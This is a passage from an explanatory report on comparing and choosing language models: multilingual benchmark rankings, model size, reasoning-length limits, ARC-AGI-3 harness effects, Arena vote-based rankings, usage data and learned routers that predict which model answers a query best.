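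The count of 56 is probably a little high, because the rival in each language was whichever model did best there, and that selection favours lucky scores. Luck of that kind could not produce a gap like the one in Burmese. But the English winner came first in more than half of the combinations. It also came first in all eleven other languages when Šuppa and Kopčan ran a separate set of 4,860 questions that they had held back. That set covered only the twelve languages of their main suite, most of which are widely used online.

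Changing the task reordered the models more than changing the questions did. Kendall's τ is another measure of agreement between rankings, and the share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2. Between the main suite and the other suites, τ ranged from 0.33 to 0.64, so between 18 and 34 pairs in every 100 swapped. Between the main suite and the fresh questions, which came from the same datasets and languages, τ was 0.91, so fewer than 5 pairs in 100 swapped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna came eighth of ten on the main suite but first on exams written in each local language, by 0.600 to 0.536. A test of the kind of task and language a model will be used for is therefore more useful for choosing one than a larger test of something else. Rankings based on people's votes also have different leaders in different languages, though votes measure preference rather than correctness.

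### Why a larger model can lose

The editorial benchmark found no link between a model's size and its score. On ten measures, the rank correlation ranged from −0.19 to +0.13. But with only 17 models, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to +0.6, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for larger models.

Size also meant gigabytes of storage, not the number of parameters. One model with 35 billion parameters appears three times, at 23, 38 and 71 GB, because the versions store each parameter with different precision. More precision did not help, as the 38 GB version found one fewer rule breach than the 23 GB version, and the 71 GB version found seven fewer than the 38 GB version. These three entries weaken any link between storage and score, but they don't show whether having more parameters helps.

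One better-documented reason a smaller model can win is that it was trained for a particular kind of work. Šuppa and Kopčan compared Clef-flash, a model with nine billion parameters that its developer had trained to make typed decisions, with general models without that training. On the main suite, Clef-flash scored 0.631. The general model from which it was built scored 0.477, and a newer general model with 27 billion parameters, three times as many as Clef-flash, scored 0.584.

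Newer models often benefit from better training too. In the cardiology benchmark, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 59.72, beating the 57.04 of its predecessor Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. In the editorial benchmark, a 17 GB Qwen model found 33 rule breaches, while an older 23 GB one found 25. Neither study can show how much of the difference came from training rather than other changes between generations.

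Language coverage can also matter. Šuppa and Kopčan found that training for typed decisions removed about the same share of a general model's errors in languages with little text on the web as in languages with a lot. A model that starts out weaker in Swahili than in English will therefore tend to stay weaker in Swahili, even if specialised training improves it in both languages. The losses in Burmese and other languages show that a lead in English may not carry over, but they don't establish that the smaller model won, because developers have not disclosed the sizes of several of the strongest decision models.

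A model can also be capable of answering a question and still fail to return a usable answer. In the editorial benchmark's search for rule breaches, 12 of the 62 combinations of model, prompt and settings yielded no findings. In three, the model used its entire allowance of 24,576 tokens on reasoning and never answered. Two ran out of time, five produced output from which the marking program couldn't extract any findings, and two stopped after about a hundred tokens.

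The wording of the prompt strongly affected some of these failures. One 14 GB model, asked to list every breach, repeated a single finding 358 times over 37 minutes and scored 4 out of 40. When the prompt divided the rules into eight areas, the same model scored 19 in 156 seconds. Of the 14 models tested with both prompts, nine did better with the second, two did worse, and three found nothing with either. Predictions based on a model's size or general ability will miss failures like these, but a single trial with the intended prompt would reveal most of them.

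### How long the models may think

Many models reason in writing before they answer, so a limit on output is also a limit on thinking. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, varied that limit from 64 to 4,096 tokens for four open models. They used three benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; MATH-500, which has competition mathematics; and GPQA Diamond. An answer that reached the limit before giving a result counted as wrong. The leader changed on all three:

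| Benchmark | Leader at 256 tokens | Leader at 1,024 tokens | Leader at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

The change in ranking on GSM8K is solid. At 256 tokens, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama led OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by about 14 points, but with a higher token limit the smaller model was clearly ahead. The final leads on MATH-500 and GPQA were 3.7 points and one point, and neither was statistically significant. The early leader on GPQA, the eight-billion-parameter Llama, scored below chance. Even at 512 tokens, where its lead was significant, it got only 21.2%, while guessing among the four options would get 25%. It led because its rivals hit the token limit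 more often.

A limit on answer length can lower a strong model's ranking. Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B writes long reasoning, and 59.7% of its GPQA answers were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. On MATH-500 at the same limit, GPT-OSS 20B led when every question counted. Qwen-3 32B led, with 86.7%, on the questions that all four models finished, which were probably easier than average. The ranking on every question is the right guide for a user with a strict limit on length or delay, but not for one who can let the models finish.

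The token limit also changes how much choosing among the models can improve accuracy. On GSM8K the oracle beat the best single model by 16.9 points at 256 tokens but by only 3.5 at 4,096, because at the higher limit the models mostly solved the same problems.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that raising the length limit sometimes made a model lose an answer it had previously got right. After they excluded unfinished answers, this happened on between 3% and 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. They interpret these losses as overthinking, in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer. Some of the losses may instead come from run-to-run variation. They assumed that a temperature of zero made every run repeatable, but Lee's results show that it does not. In Lee's data, 2.8% of all marks went from right to wrong on a rerun. If that happened independently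 at each of four increases in the limit, about 11% of questions would show at least one loss without any overthinking. That figure would be lower if the same unstable questions kept changing, but without repeated runs at the same limit, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to overthinking.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson's other main piece of evidence has the same weakness, because random changes would produce much the same pattern. Between 86% and 94% of the affected questions were affected for only one of the four models, which they take to mean that overthinking is specific to each model.

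### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that models get worse as some resource, originally model size, increases. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. These tasks showed that larger models are not always better, but because the tasks were chosen for this pattern, they could not show how common it was.

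By 2025 attention had moved to how long models reason. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer. To find harm, the researchers had to build a set of five main tasks, and accuracy fell on some of them as reasoning grew. Longer reasoning did little damage when reasoning models were given the tasks from the 2023 prize. Tasks on which larger models do worse are therefore not necessarily tasks on which longer reasoning hurts, and evidence of one problem is weak evidence of the other.

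Some of the harm from longer reasoning comes from how developers trained the model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. When a model without reasoning training reasoned for longer, its accuracy collapsed, and a model with standard training showed no clear benefit. A training method that rewarded good reasoning steps removed the problem, and accuracy rose to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for wasteful reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. So better training can make longer reasoning useful, but only up to a point.

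None of this makes a smaller model or a shorter answer the better default. When two models come from the same developer, the larger or more expensive one usually wins:

| Study and measure | Larger or more expensive model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of 13 cardiology tasks | GPT-5.4: 62.55 | GPT-5.4 Mini: 59.39 |
| Lee, right in both runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 239 of 293 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 223 of 293 |
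| Šuppa and Kopčan, main suite | Clef, 27 billion parameters: 0.674 | Clef-flash, 9 billion: 0.631 |
| Guedes de Souza and Panisson, GSM8K at 4,096 tokens | Llama 3.3 70B: 77.6% | Llama 3 8B: 67.0% |
| *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, rule breaches found | GPT-OSS 120B: 16 of 40 | GPT-OSS 20B: 19 of 40 |

The one exception is a difference of three rule breaches in a single manuscript. The pattern did not hold on every suite, since Clef-flash beat Clef on a test of sorting requests by intent. Unlike most of these comparisons, the Qwen ones favored the smaller model because it was also newer. Kearns found the same general advantage for larger models among thousands of open models. Size is a reasonable guide within one developer's current range, but a poor one for comparing models from different developers or generations.

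The stronger model's advantage may also depend on how hard the task is. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's strongest public model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that it would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one commentator's judgement rather than a test, though it would explain why a benchmark of mostly routine questions can put the two models close together.

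### ARC-AGI-3: two leaders that change places

A benchmark measures a model together with its harness, the software that controls what the model sees at each step and what it can keep for the next. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. It puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it finishes them compared with people.

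In November 2026 the order of two leading models depended on the harness. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's review, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100% with a special setup. That setup used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, so the 100% isn't directly comparable with Fable's 79%.

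*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference between the two setups. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000.

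Extra reasoning helped on the standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum on the standard harness lifted the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, every setting from medium upwards scored between 98.4% and 99.9%.

Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness was already a record, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter added 37 points, but the best score ARC Prize had verified in July was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin more usefully reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so even the official figures changed.

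The leader had also changed earlier, in July. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With Schema, Anthropic's models scored 98.98% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, so Sol lost the lead it had held in ARC Prize's verified results.

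These conditions were closer to equal than those of November, but they still differed. Sol's verified 7.78% came from a set of games that ARC Prize keeps partly private, while Zeng and colleagues used the public set, on which Sol had scored 13.33% without Schema. In both Schema runs, any game with a score below 80 got a second attempt, and the higher score counted. Sol made its own second attempts with more reasoning effort, but in the Anthropic run Claude Opus 4.8 played first and Claude Fable 5 made the second attempts. The 98.98% therefore came from two models, and the comparison cannot show whether either alone would have beaten Sol.

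## Rankings from human votes, and popularity as a guide

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by human votes, so it can cover tasks with no answer key, such as writing a tactful email or a good story. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer, so a wrong answer that reads well can win.

### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses a method that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a score θ, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

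P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

A computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert the result to a chess-style scale, on which a lead of D points means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should therefore win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91%.

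The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time, each preference has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This is useful when a site has dozens of models and few votes on each pair, but it assumes that a single order fits all voters and prompts. If French speakers prefer A and Thai speakers prefer C, the method averages their preferences.

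Arena scores are meaningful only relative to each other. In May 2025, Arena began adjusting its main ranking for style, such as the length and formatting of answers, which can win votes regardless of content. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) had to add 59.2 points to all earlier scores to make them comparable with later ones.

### How well one ranking fits the votes

An analysis published in May 2026 covered 89,193 Arena votes with a clear winner and 19,375 ties, with a tie counted as half a win for each model. The votes involved 52 models released between July 2024 and July 2025 and prompts in 116 languages. Newer models have since replaced these, so the analysis is useful for judging the method rather than for picking a model.

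The researchers report that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel out, presumably meaning that a vote for A over B cancels a vote for B over A. If 60 voters prefer A and 30 prefer B, 60 of the 90 votes cancel, even though voters clearly prefer A by two to one. The 52 models form 1,326 possible pairs, which would get about 67 votes each if the votes were evenly spread. With that many votes per pair, random voting would cancel about 90% of them, so the actual votes contain real information even though many of them conflict.

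The conflict may arise because some groups of voters consistently prefer A while others consistently prefer B, or because everyone leans towards A but often picks B. Separate rankings for each group would help only in the first case. The Arena data do not identify voters, so the researchers could not tell which explanation applied to individual people.

They also report that no model in the top 50 has more than a 0.53 chance of beating another, but this doesn't match their own scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1144 points and GPT-4o mini is 50th with 876. That 268-point gap gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a 0.66 chance of winning under their conversion, which uses e where the chess formula uses 10, or 0.82 under the chess formula. The 0.53 figure does fit the top five models, which are 53 points apart. One global ranking can therefore separate the best models from the weakest, but it is almost no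 help in predicting which of the top five a voter will prefer.

### Separate rankings for separate groups

The researchers then grouped the votes by language, language family, task, and combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. Grouping by language separated the models far more clearly than grouping by task did, increasing the spread of their scores by two orders of magnitude. The same model could rank near the top in one language and far down in another. This agrees with Šuppa and Kopčan's finding that the best model in English is often not the best in other languages.

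A hundredfold increase in spread is too large to believe, however. The global scores span 277 points, and a hundred times that is nearly 28,000. Even if spread means variance here, the range would grow tenfold to about 2,800 points, and the best model would lose to the worst about once in a thousand votes. Small groups can produce such numbers by chance. Fifty votes among 52 models leave most models with one or two comparisons, and the best-fitting score for a model that has won all its comparisons is infinite. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred an experimental Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 to an experimental Amazon model. The method ranked all four, although nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

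To see whether the sharpening was real, the researchers also fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to votes grouped by the hour they were cast. The rankings for combinations of language and task had substantially more win probabilities near 0 and 1 than either of these. Chance would sharpen the rankings for random groups too, so this is good evidence that language and task matter, provided the random groups were as small as the real ones. It doesn't show how much of the hundredfold increase is real. Group size may also explain part of language's advantage over task, because 116 languages divide the votes into much smaller groups than ten task labels do.

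### Five rankings that cover most votes

The researchers use the term "portfolio" for a small set of rankings meant to serve nearly everyone. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning, for example at least 65%. A portfolio of five rankings covered 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. At the 65% threshold, one search method chose five rankings from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge.

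This is weak evidence that voters fall into five camps, because coverage is a very generous measure. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings agrees with it, and the ranking is chosen after the vote. Five random orderings with widely spaced scores would do just as well. Each has an even chance of agreeing with a given vote, so at least one agrees 1 − (1/2)^5 of the time, or 97%. Two exactly opposite orderings would cover every vote. Oddly, none of the five rankings came from English prompts, although English is the most common language on the site.

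The researchers also chose six models that together cover about twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking, 39% against 21%. Keeping a few models for different groups of users is sensible, but this comparison probably overstates the gain because the two figures were measured differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first choice on both lists, covered 16.2% of votes on one and 10.6% on the other.

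### A score that depends on the prompt

Instead of splitting the votes into ever smaller groups, one can fit all of them together and let each model's score change with the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, replace the fixed score with

θ_i(x) = β_0i + x · β_i,

where x describes the prompt, β_0i is model i's basic score and β_i records how much each feature of the prompt helps or hurts it. The win probability follows the same formula as before. They applied this to ten models from an Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, using ten labels such as code, creativity and mathematics. They did not include language, so the method has yet to use the feature that mattered most in the other analysis.

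Their method also estimates how uncertain each rank is. For a given prompt, it estimates the difference between two models' scores, with a margin of error wide enough to hold for a whole set of comparisons at once. If zero falls outside that margin, the model with the higher estimated score is reliably better. If two of ten models are reliably better than Grok-4 and two are reliably worse, Grok-4's true rank is between 3 and 8. With M models, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number that are reliably better, and its worst is M minus the number that are reliably worse.

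These are some of the estimated ranks among the ten models for prompts with a single label, with the 95% range in brackets:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) |

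Some models' ranks differ between tasks even after allowing for uncertainty. Qwen-Max was among the top four for code but no better than sixth for prompts with highly specific requirements, where Grok-4 was reliably first. Most other differences are unresolved. Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculated a hundred such ranges of possible ranks, each with a 95% chance of being right, so a few are probably wrong.

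The method adds up the effects of a prompt's labels, so it treats "code" as having the same effect whether or not the prompt also involves mathematics. This matters for realistic prompts with several labels. Grok-4 ranked fifth for code alone but reliably last for a mixture of code and five other labels. The drop could reflect a real weakness in complex programming, or it could result from adding six separately estimated effects. Counting the votes on such prompts directly would help to show which explanation is right.

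### When the right answer is a partial order

A partial order ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found one in an older set of about 55,000 comparisons, using five of the models and only the prompt's length as a feature. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens, GPT-4-1106 ranked first, GPT-4-0613 second and the small open model Vicuna-7b last. The votes didn't show whether GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1 should be third. A complete ranking would have had to put one above the other without real evidence, and someone who followed it might have paid more without getting better answers. With the partial order, that person can choose between the two on price or speed.

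The ranges widen as prompts get longer. Above about 1,127 tokens, every model's range is 1–5, including Vicuna's, so the votes no longer rule out any order. Each model's score is a straight line in the prompt's length, so the effect of any error in its slope grows with length. No two slopes were reliably different, which guarantees that the ranges eventually cover every rank. The five models may still differ in quality on long prompts, but these votes are not enough to tell which are better. For prompts this long, a small test would be more useful than any ranking from these votes.

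### Downloads and likes

Arena voters don't know which models they are judging. People who download a model or pay for it do know, and they also care about its price, its speed and how well it fits their software. Popularity therefore reflects these factors as well as quality.

The most direct test of whether popularity tracks quality used small classifiers, not chatbots. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral on tweets, product reviews and financial news. On the easy examples, the rank correlation between downloads and accuracy (measured by the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones) was between 0.20 and 0.27. On the same bell-curve assumption as for benchmarks, even 0.27 means that the more downloaded of two models is the worse one about 41%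 of the time. The correlation with likes was no higher. After every model had further training on the same kind of data, the more popular ones did slightly worse on easy examples and slightly better on hard ones.

The study mostly compares models that almost nobody used, because the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads. Its example of an overrated model is also misleading. A German sentiment model ranked 12th for downloads but 266th for accuracy on easy English tweets. People were probably downloading it for German, which it may do well. Popularity can be a fair sign of quality on the task most users have but a poor one on other tasks.

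Even the measures of popularity disagree. Across 66,909 Hugging Face models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. Lambert and Brand explain that any request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from bots and automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from its own copy also counts once. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads they track, which reflects what fits on ordinary hardware more than which models give the best answers. Alibaba's Qwen is far ahead of every other open family in downloads, but DeepSeek led the open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, where people pay to have text generated.

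### What drives usage

OpenRouter's traffic is a better measure of popularity than downloads because it counts the tokens that models process. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared the weekly shares of this traffic for 261 model versions with their prices, speeds and general capability, which they estimated from benchmark scores. Capability had by far the largest effect. A model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one had about 15 times its share. Doubling the price was associated with a 38% lower share, and doubling the speed with a share about 12% higher.

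Raw usage data understate the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Zhang and colleagues' estimate is more informative because it accounts for capability, though they warn that other unmeasured advantages of expensive models may still make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

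Defaults and habit also affect which models people use. *State of AI* links a sudden change in how people used xAI's models in November 2025 to free access through some consumer applications. It also found that about 40% of the users who took up Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among later arrivals. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the companies it studied on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used a single model in any given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their usage to one model. A company that relies on one model for every task is at most choosing the best single model, so its traffic contains little information about which model suits which task.

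*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that OpenRouter users often chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Closed models, which only their developers and partners can offer, accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at about six times the price of open ones. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty or lack of information as reasons, but could not separate their effects. The closed models may also have been better at the users' own tasks in ways that general benchmarks don't measure. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models, so the preference for closed ones may be stronger elsewhere.

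That preference did not last on OpenRouter. In June 2026, open models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to the venture investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Usage shares can go out of date in weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, even though the model has not changed.

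### Usage by task

For choosing a model for one task, usage within that task should be a better guide than total usage. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of capability on a model's share of usage separately for twelve uses. In the table, a coefficient of 3 means one standard deviation of extra capability multiplies a model's share of that use by e³, or about 20, and a coefficient of 0 means it makes no difference.

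| Use | Effect of capability, April 2024 to May 2025 | Effect of capability, April 2024 to October 2026 | Time for a leading model's share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 1.93 | 9 weeks |
| Finance | 2.20 | 0.65 | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 1.83 | 0.22 | no decline |
| Trivia | 0.54 | 0.03 | 37 weeks |

Programmers move quickly to more capable models, so a large share of recent programming traffic is a reasonable sign of a strong model. A large share of translation traffic, however, could belong to a model that people adopted a year ago and never reconsidered. The coefficients for the longer period are lower partly because the later data list only the 50 most used models in each category, but the four uses rank in the same order.

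None of these studies compares a chat model's share of a task with its measured quality on that task. Zhang and colleagues use one general capability score for all twelve uses, so their results cannot show whether the most popular translation model translates best. Demirer and colleagues found that no model leads in every use, and that much less capable models dominate translation and role-play. Those models may be especially good at these tasks, or users may find them good enough and like the price. Usage rankings would look the same in both cases, so finding out which explanation holds for translation would require testing the models on translations.

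## Predictors trained on records of past answers

A results table shows which past queries each model got right. If similar queries tend to suit the same models, the table can also be used to estimate how well each model will answer a new query. Most routers rely on this idea and differ mainly in what they learn from the table.

### From a results table to a choice

The usual method starts by turning every past query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. When a new query arrives, the router computes its embedding, uses it to estimate each model's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the model with the highest result:

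utility = (1 − w) × predicted success − w × normalised cost.

The user sets the weight w between 0, where only success counts, and 1, where only cost does. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) normalises cost to the same 0-to-1 scale as success by dividing each model's output price by the highest price in the pool. GPT-4o, at $10 per million tokens, has a cost of 1, and DeepSeek-Chat, at $0.28, has a cost of 0.028.

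The simplest estimate of success comes from the nearest neighbours, the past queries whose embeddings are closest to the new one. Suppose that among the ten nearest, model A was right on 8 and model B on 7, and that their normalised costs are 1 and 0.1:

| w | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | tie |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | B |

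The choice flips where w equals the difference in predicted success divided by the sum of the differences in predicted success and cost, which here is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1.

The meaning of this weight depends on which models are in the pool. If someone adds a model that costs four times as much as A, A's normalised cost falls to 0.25 and B's to 0.025. The choice then flips at about w = 0.31, although nothing about A or B has changed. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, avoid this by subtracting λ times the cost in dollars. The most a user would pay to turn a wrong answer into a right one is then 1/λ dollars, so λ = 1,000 means a right answer is worth a tenth of a cent.

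Even a tiny cost penalty affects the choice of model when several would answer the query correctly. Agrawal and Gupta used RouterBench, a table of 11 models' results on 36,497 prompts, and removed some prompts, including those that no model solved. The cheapest of the top-scoring models had fewer than 20 billion parameters on 52.8% of the remaining prompts and was GPT-4 on only 2.0%.

### Nearest neighbours and clusters

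According to Moslem and Kelleher, Shnitzer and colleagues developed an early version of this approach. They split routing into a separate yes-or-no prediction for each model, using nearest neighbours to predict whether it would answer a given query correctly. The method needs no training beyond storing the table of past results, and adding a model only requires running it on the stored queries.

Predicting a model's performance from its past answers to similar queries assumes that queries with similar text are equally hard for that model. Embeddings capture topic and wording well, but two questions about the same theorem can have similar embeddings even if one asks for its statement and the other for a proof.

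Ten neighbours are also a small sample. If A and B each had a 75% chance of answering queries like this one correctly, and their errors were independent, A would get more of the ten right than B about 40% of the time. Using more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in less similar queries. If the whole table counts as neighbours, every query gets the same estimate, and with w = 0 the router always picks the best single model.

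Clustering is a compromise between these extremes. A common method, k-means, sorts past queries into a fixed number of groups, placing each query in the group whose average embedding is closest to its own. The router records each model's success rate in each group and uses the rates of the nearest group to predict how each model will do on a new query. This is a task table whose task types come from the data instead of from a person. A group may contain hundreds of queries, so its rates are steadier than those from ten neighbours. But the router sends every query in a group to the same model, which works only if those queries require fairly similar abilities.

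Both methods are easiest to use with a complete table, which most organisations don't have. Their logs usually contain only one model's answer to each query. If staff sent the hard queries to the strongest model, its success rate in the logs will look too low. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that corrects for this bias. It combines a prediction of each model's score with an estimate of how likely that model was to receive the query, and the correction works if either of the two is accurate.

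### Classifiers of right and wrong answers

A trained classifier can learn patterns that cut across topics, such as how many steps a question needs. In *Fly-Swat or Cannon?*, Šakota, Peyrard and West (2023) trained a single classifier for all four models in their pool, rather than one per model, and added a token to each query to identify the model. The classifier can then use what it learns about a query from one model's results to help predict the others'. It was a small language model with 66 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 queries from 14 datasets.

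The classifier correctly predicted whether an answer would be right or wrong 81.6% of the time. A simple rule that always predicted the most common outcome for the dataset got 79.6%. The rule had to be told which dataset a query came from, while the classifier used only the query's text, so the classifier was more useful than the two-point margin suggests. But much of what it learned may have been how to recognise the dataset.

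Šakota and colleagues tested how well a predictor handles unfamiliar queries by leaving out one dataset at a time during training. Accuracy usually fell modestly, but on film reviews it fell from 86% to 39%, worse than random guessing. Forecasts for an unfamiliar kind of query can therefore be worthless, and the router does not flag them.

The classifier was also much better at spotting easy queries than at spotting those that only smaller models answered correctly. Both the largest model and at least one smaller model were right on 33% of the queries, and the router recognised 79% of these cases. On another 10.7%, a smaller model was right and the largest was wrong, and the router recognised fewer than 1% of those. The router could therefore save money, but it did not beat the largest model's overall accuracy at any budget. The oracle would have beaten the largest model by 10.7 points.

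A user of this system can set a budget for a whole batch of queries instead of choosing a weight. An optimiser then assigns queries to models to maximise total predicted success within the budget, and it may leave some queries unanswered. This method matched the largest model's accuracy at 37% of that model's cost. Giving each query in turn the model predicted to do best on it, until the money ran out, took 89%, so good predictions save much less money when the spending rule is poor.

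Agrawal and Gupta's router is easier to interpret because it combines the text's embedding with features that a person can read, such as the type of task, the apparent difficulty, the need for outside knowledge and the expected form of the answer. A user can see which features drove a choice, though the quality of the explanation depends on how accurately a program labelled the query. Their network predicts utility with the cost penalty already subtracted, so they trained a separate version for each value of λ.

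### Strong-or-weak routers

Some routers predict only whether a query needs a strong model. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained the routers in *RouteLLM* on votes from Arena. Each router estimates the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and uses the strong model if that chance reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more queries to the weak model and lowers the cost.

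Ong and colleagues had only about 65,000 usable votes covering 64 models, or roughly 32 votes per pair if spread evenly. To give the router many more examples, they sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. This assumes that the models within each group are interchangeable, so the router learns how demanding a query is but not which models are good at which tasks.

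RouteLLM tested four router designs. One weights each past vote by its similarity to the new query and calculates scores for the strong and weak models when the query arrives, so it needs no training. The others are a system of learned vectors, a small text classifier and an eight-billion-parameter language model. The main measure is the share of the quality gap between the weak and strong models that the router recovers, averaged over a range of budgets. Sending queries to the two models at random scores about 0.5.

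Trained only on Arena votes, all four designs did slightly worse than random on school arithmetic and scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on MMLU. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, raised the MMLU scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions more like Arena's prompts, the best score with votes alone was 0.61. It rose to 0.80 when Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. A small amount of data that resembles the user's queries can therefore help more than a large amount that doesn't.

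Because these routers ignore the identity of the models, they can be used on new pairs without retraining. The same routers chose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between a large and a small Llama 3.1, and the best designs scored about 0.77 on both pairs. A question's difficulty seems to carry over from one pair of strong and weak models to another. But such a router can't help choose between two models of similar overall strength when one is better at law and the other at code.

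### Learned vectors for models and queries

To separate models like these, a router has to learn something about each model. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, represent every model by a list of numbers, m, and convert each question's embedding into a list of the same length, q. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = c₁m₁q₁ + c₂m₂q₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the lists and the constants c and b until the formula reproduces the results table as closely as possible. In an example with two dimensions, each c is 1 and b is 0. If model A has the list (2, 0) and model B has (0, 2), A has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with the list (1, 0), and B has a 50% chance. For a question with the list (0, 1), the chances are reversed. Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions mean. The method assumes that a fairly small number of them explains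 the pattern of right and wrong answers.

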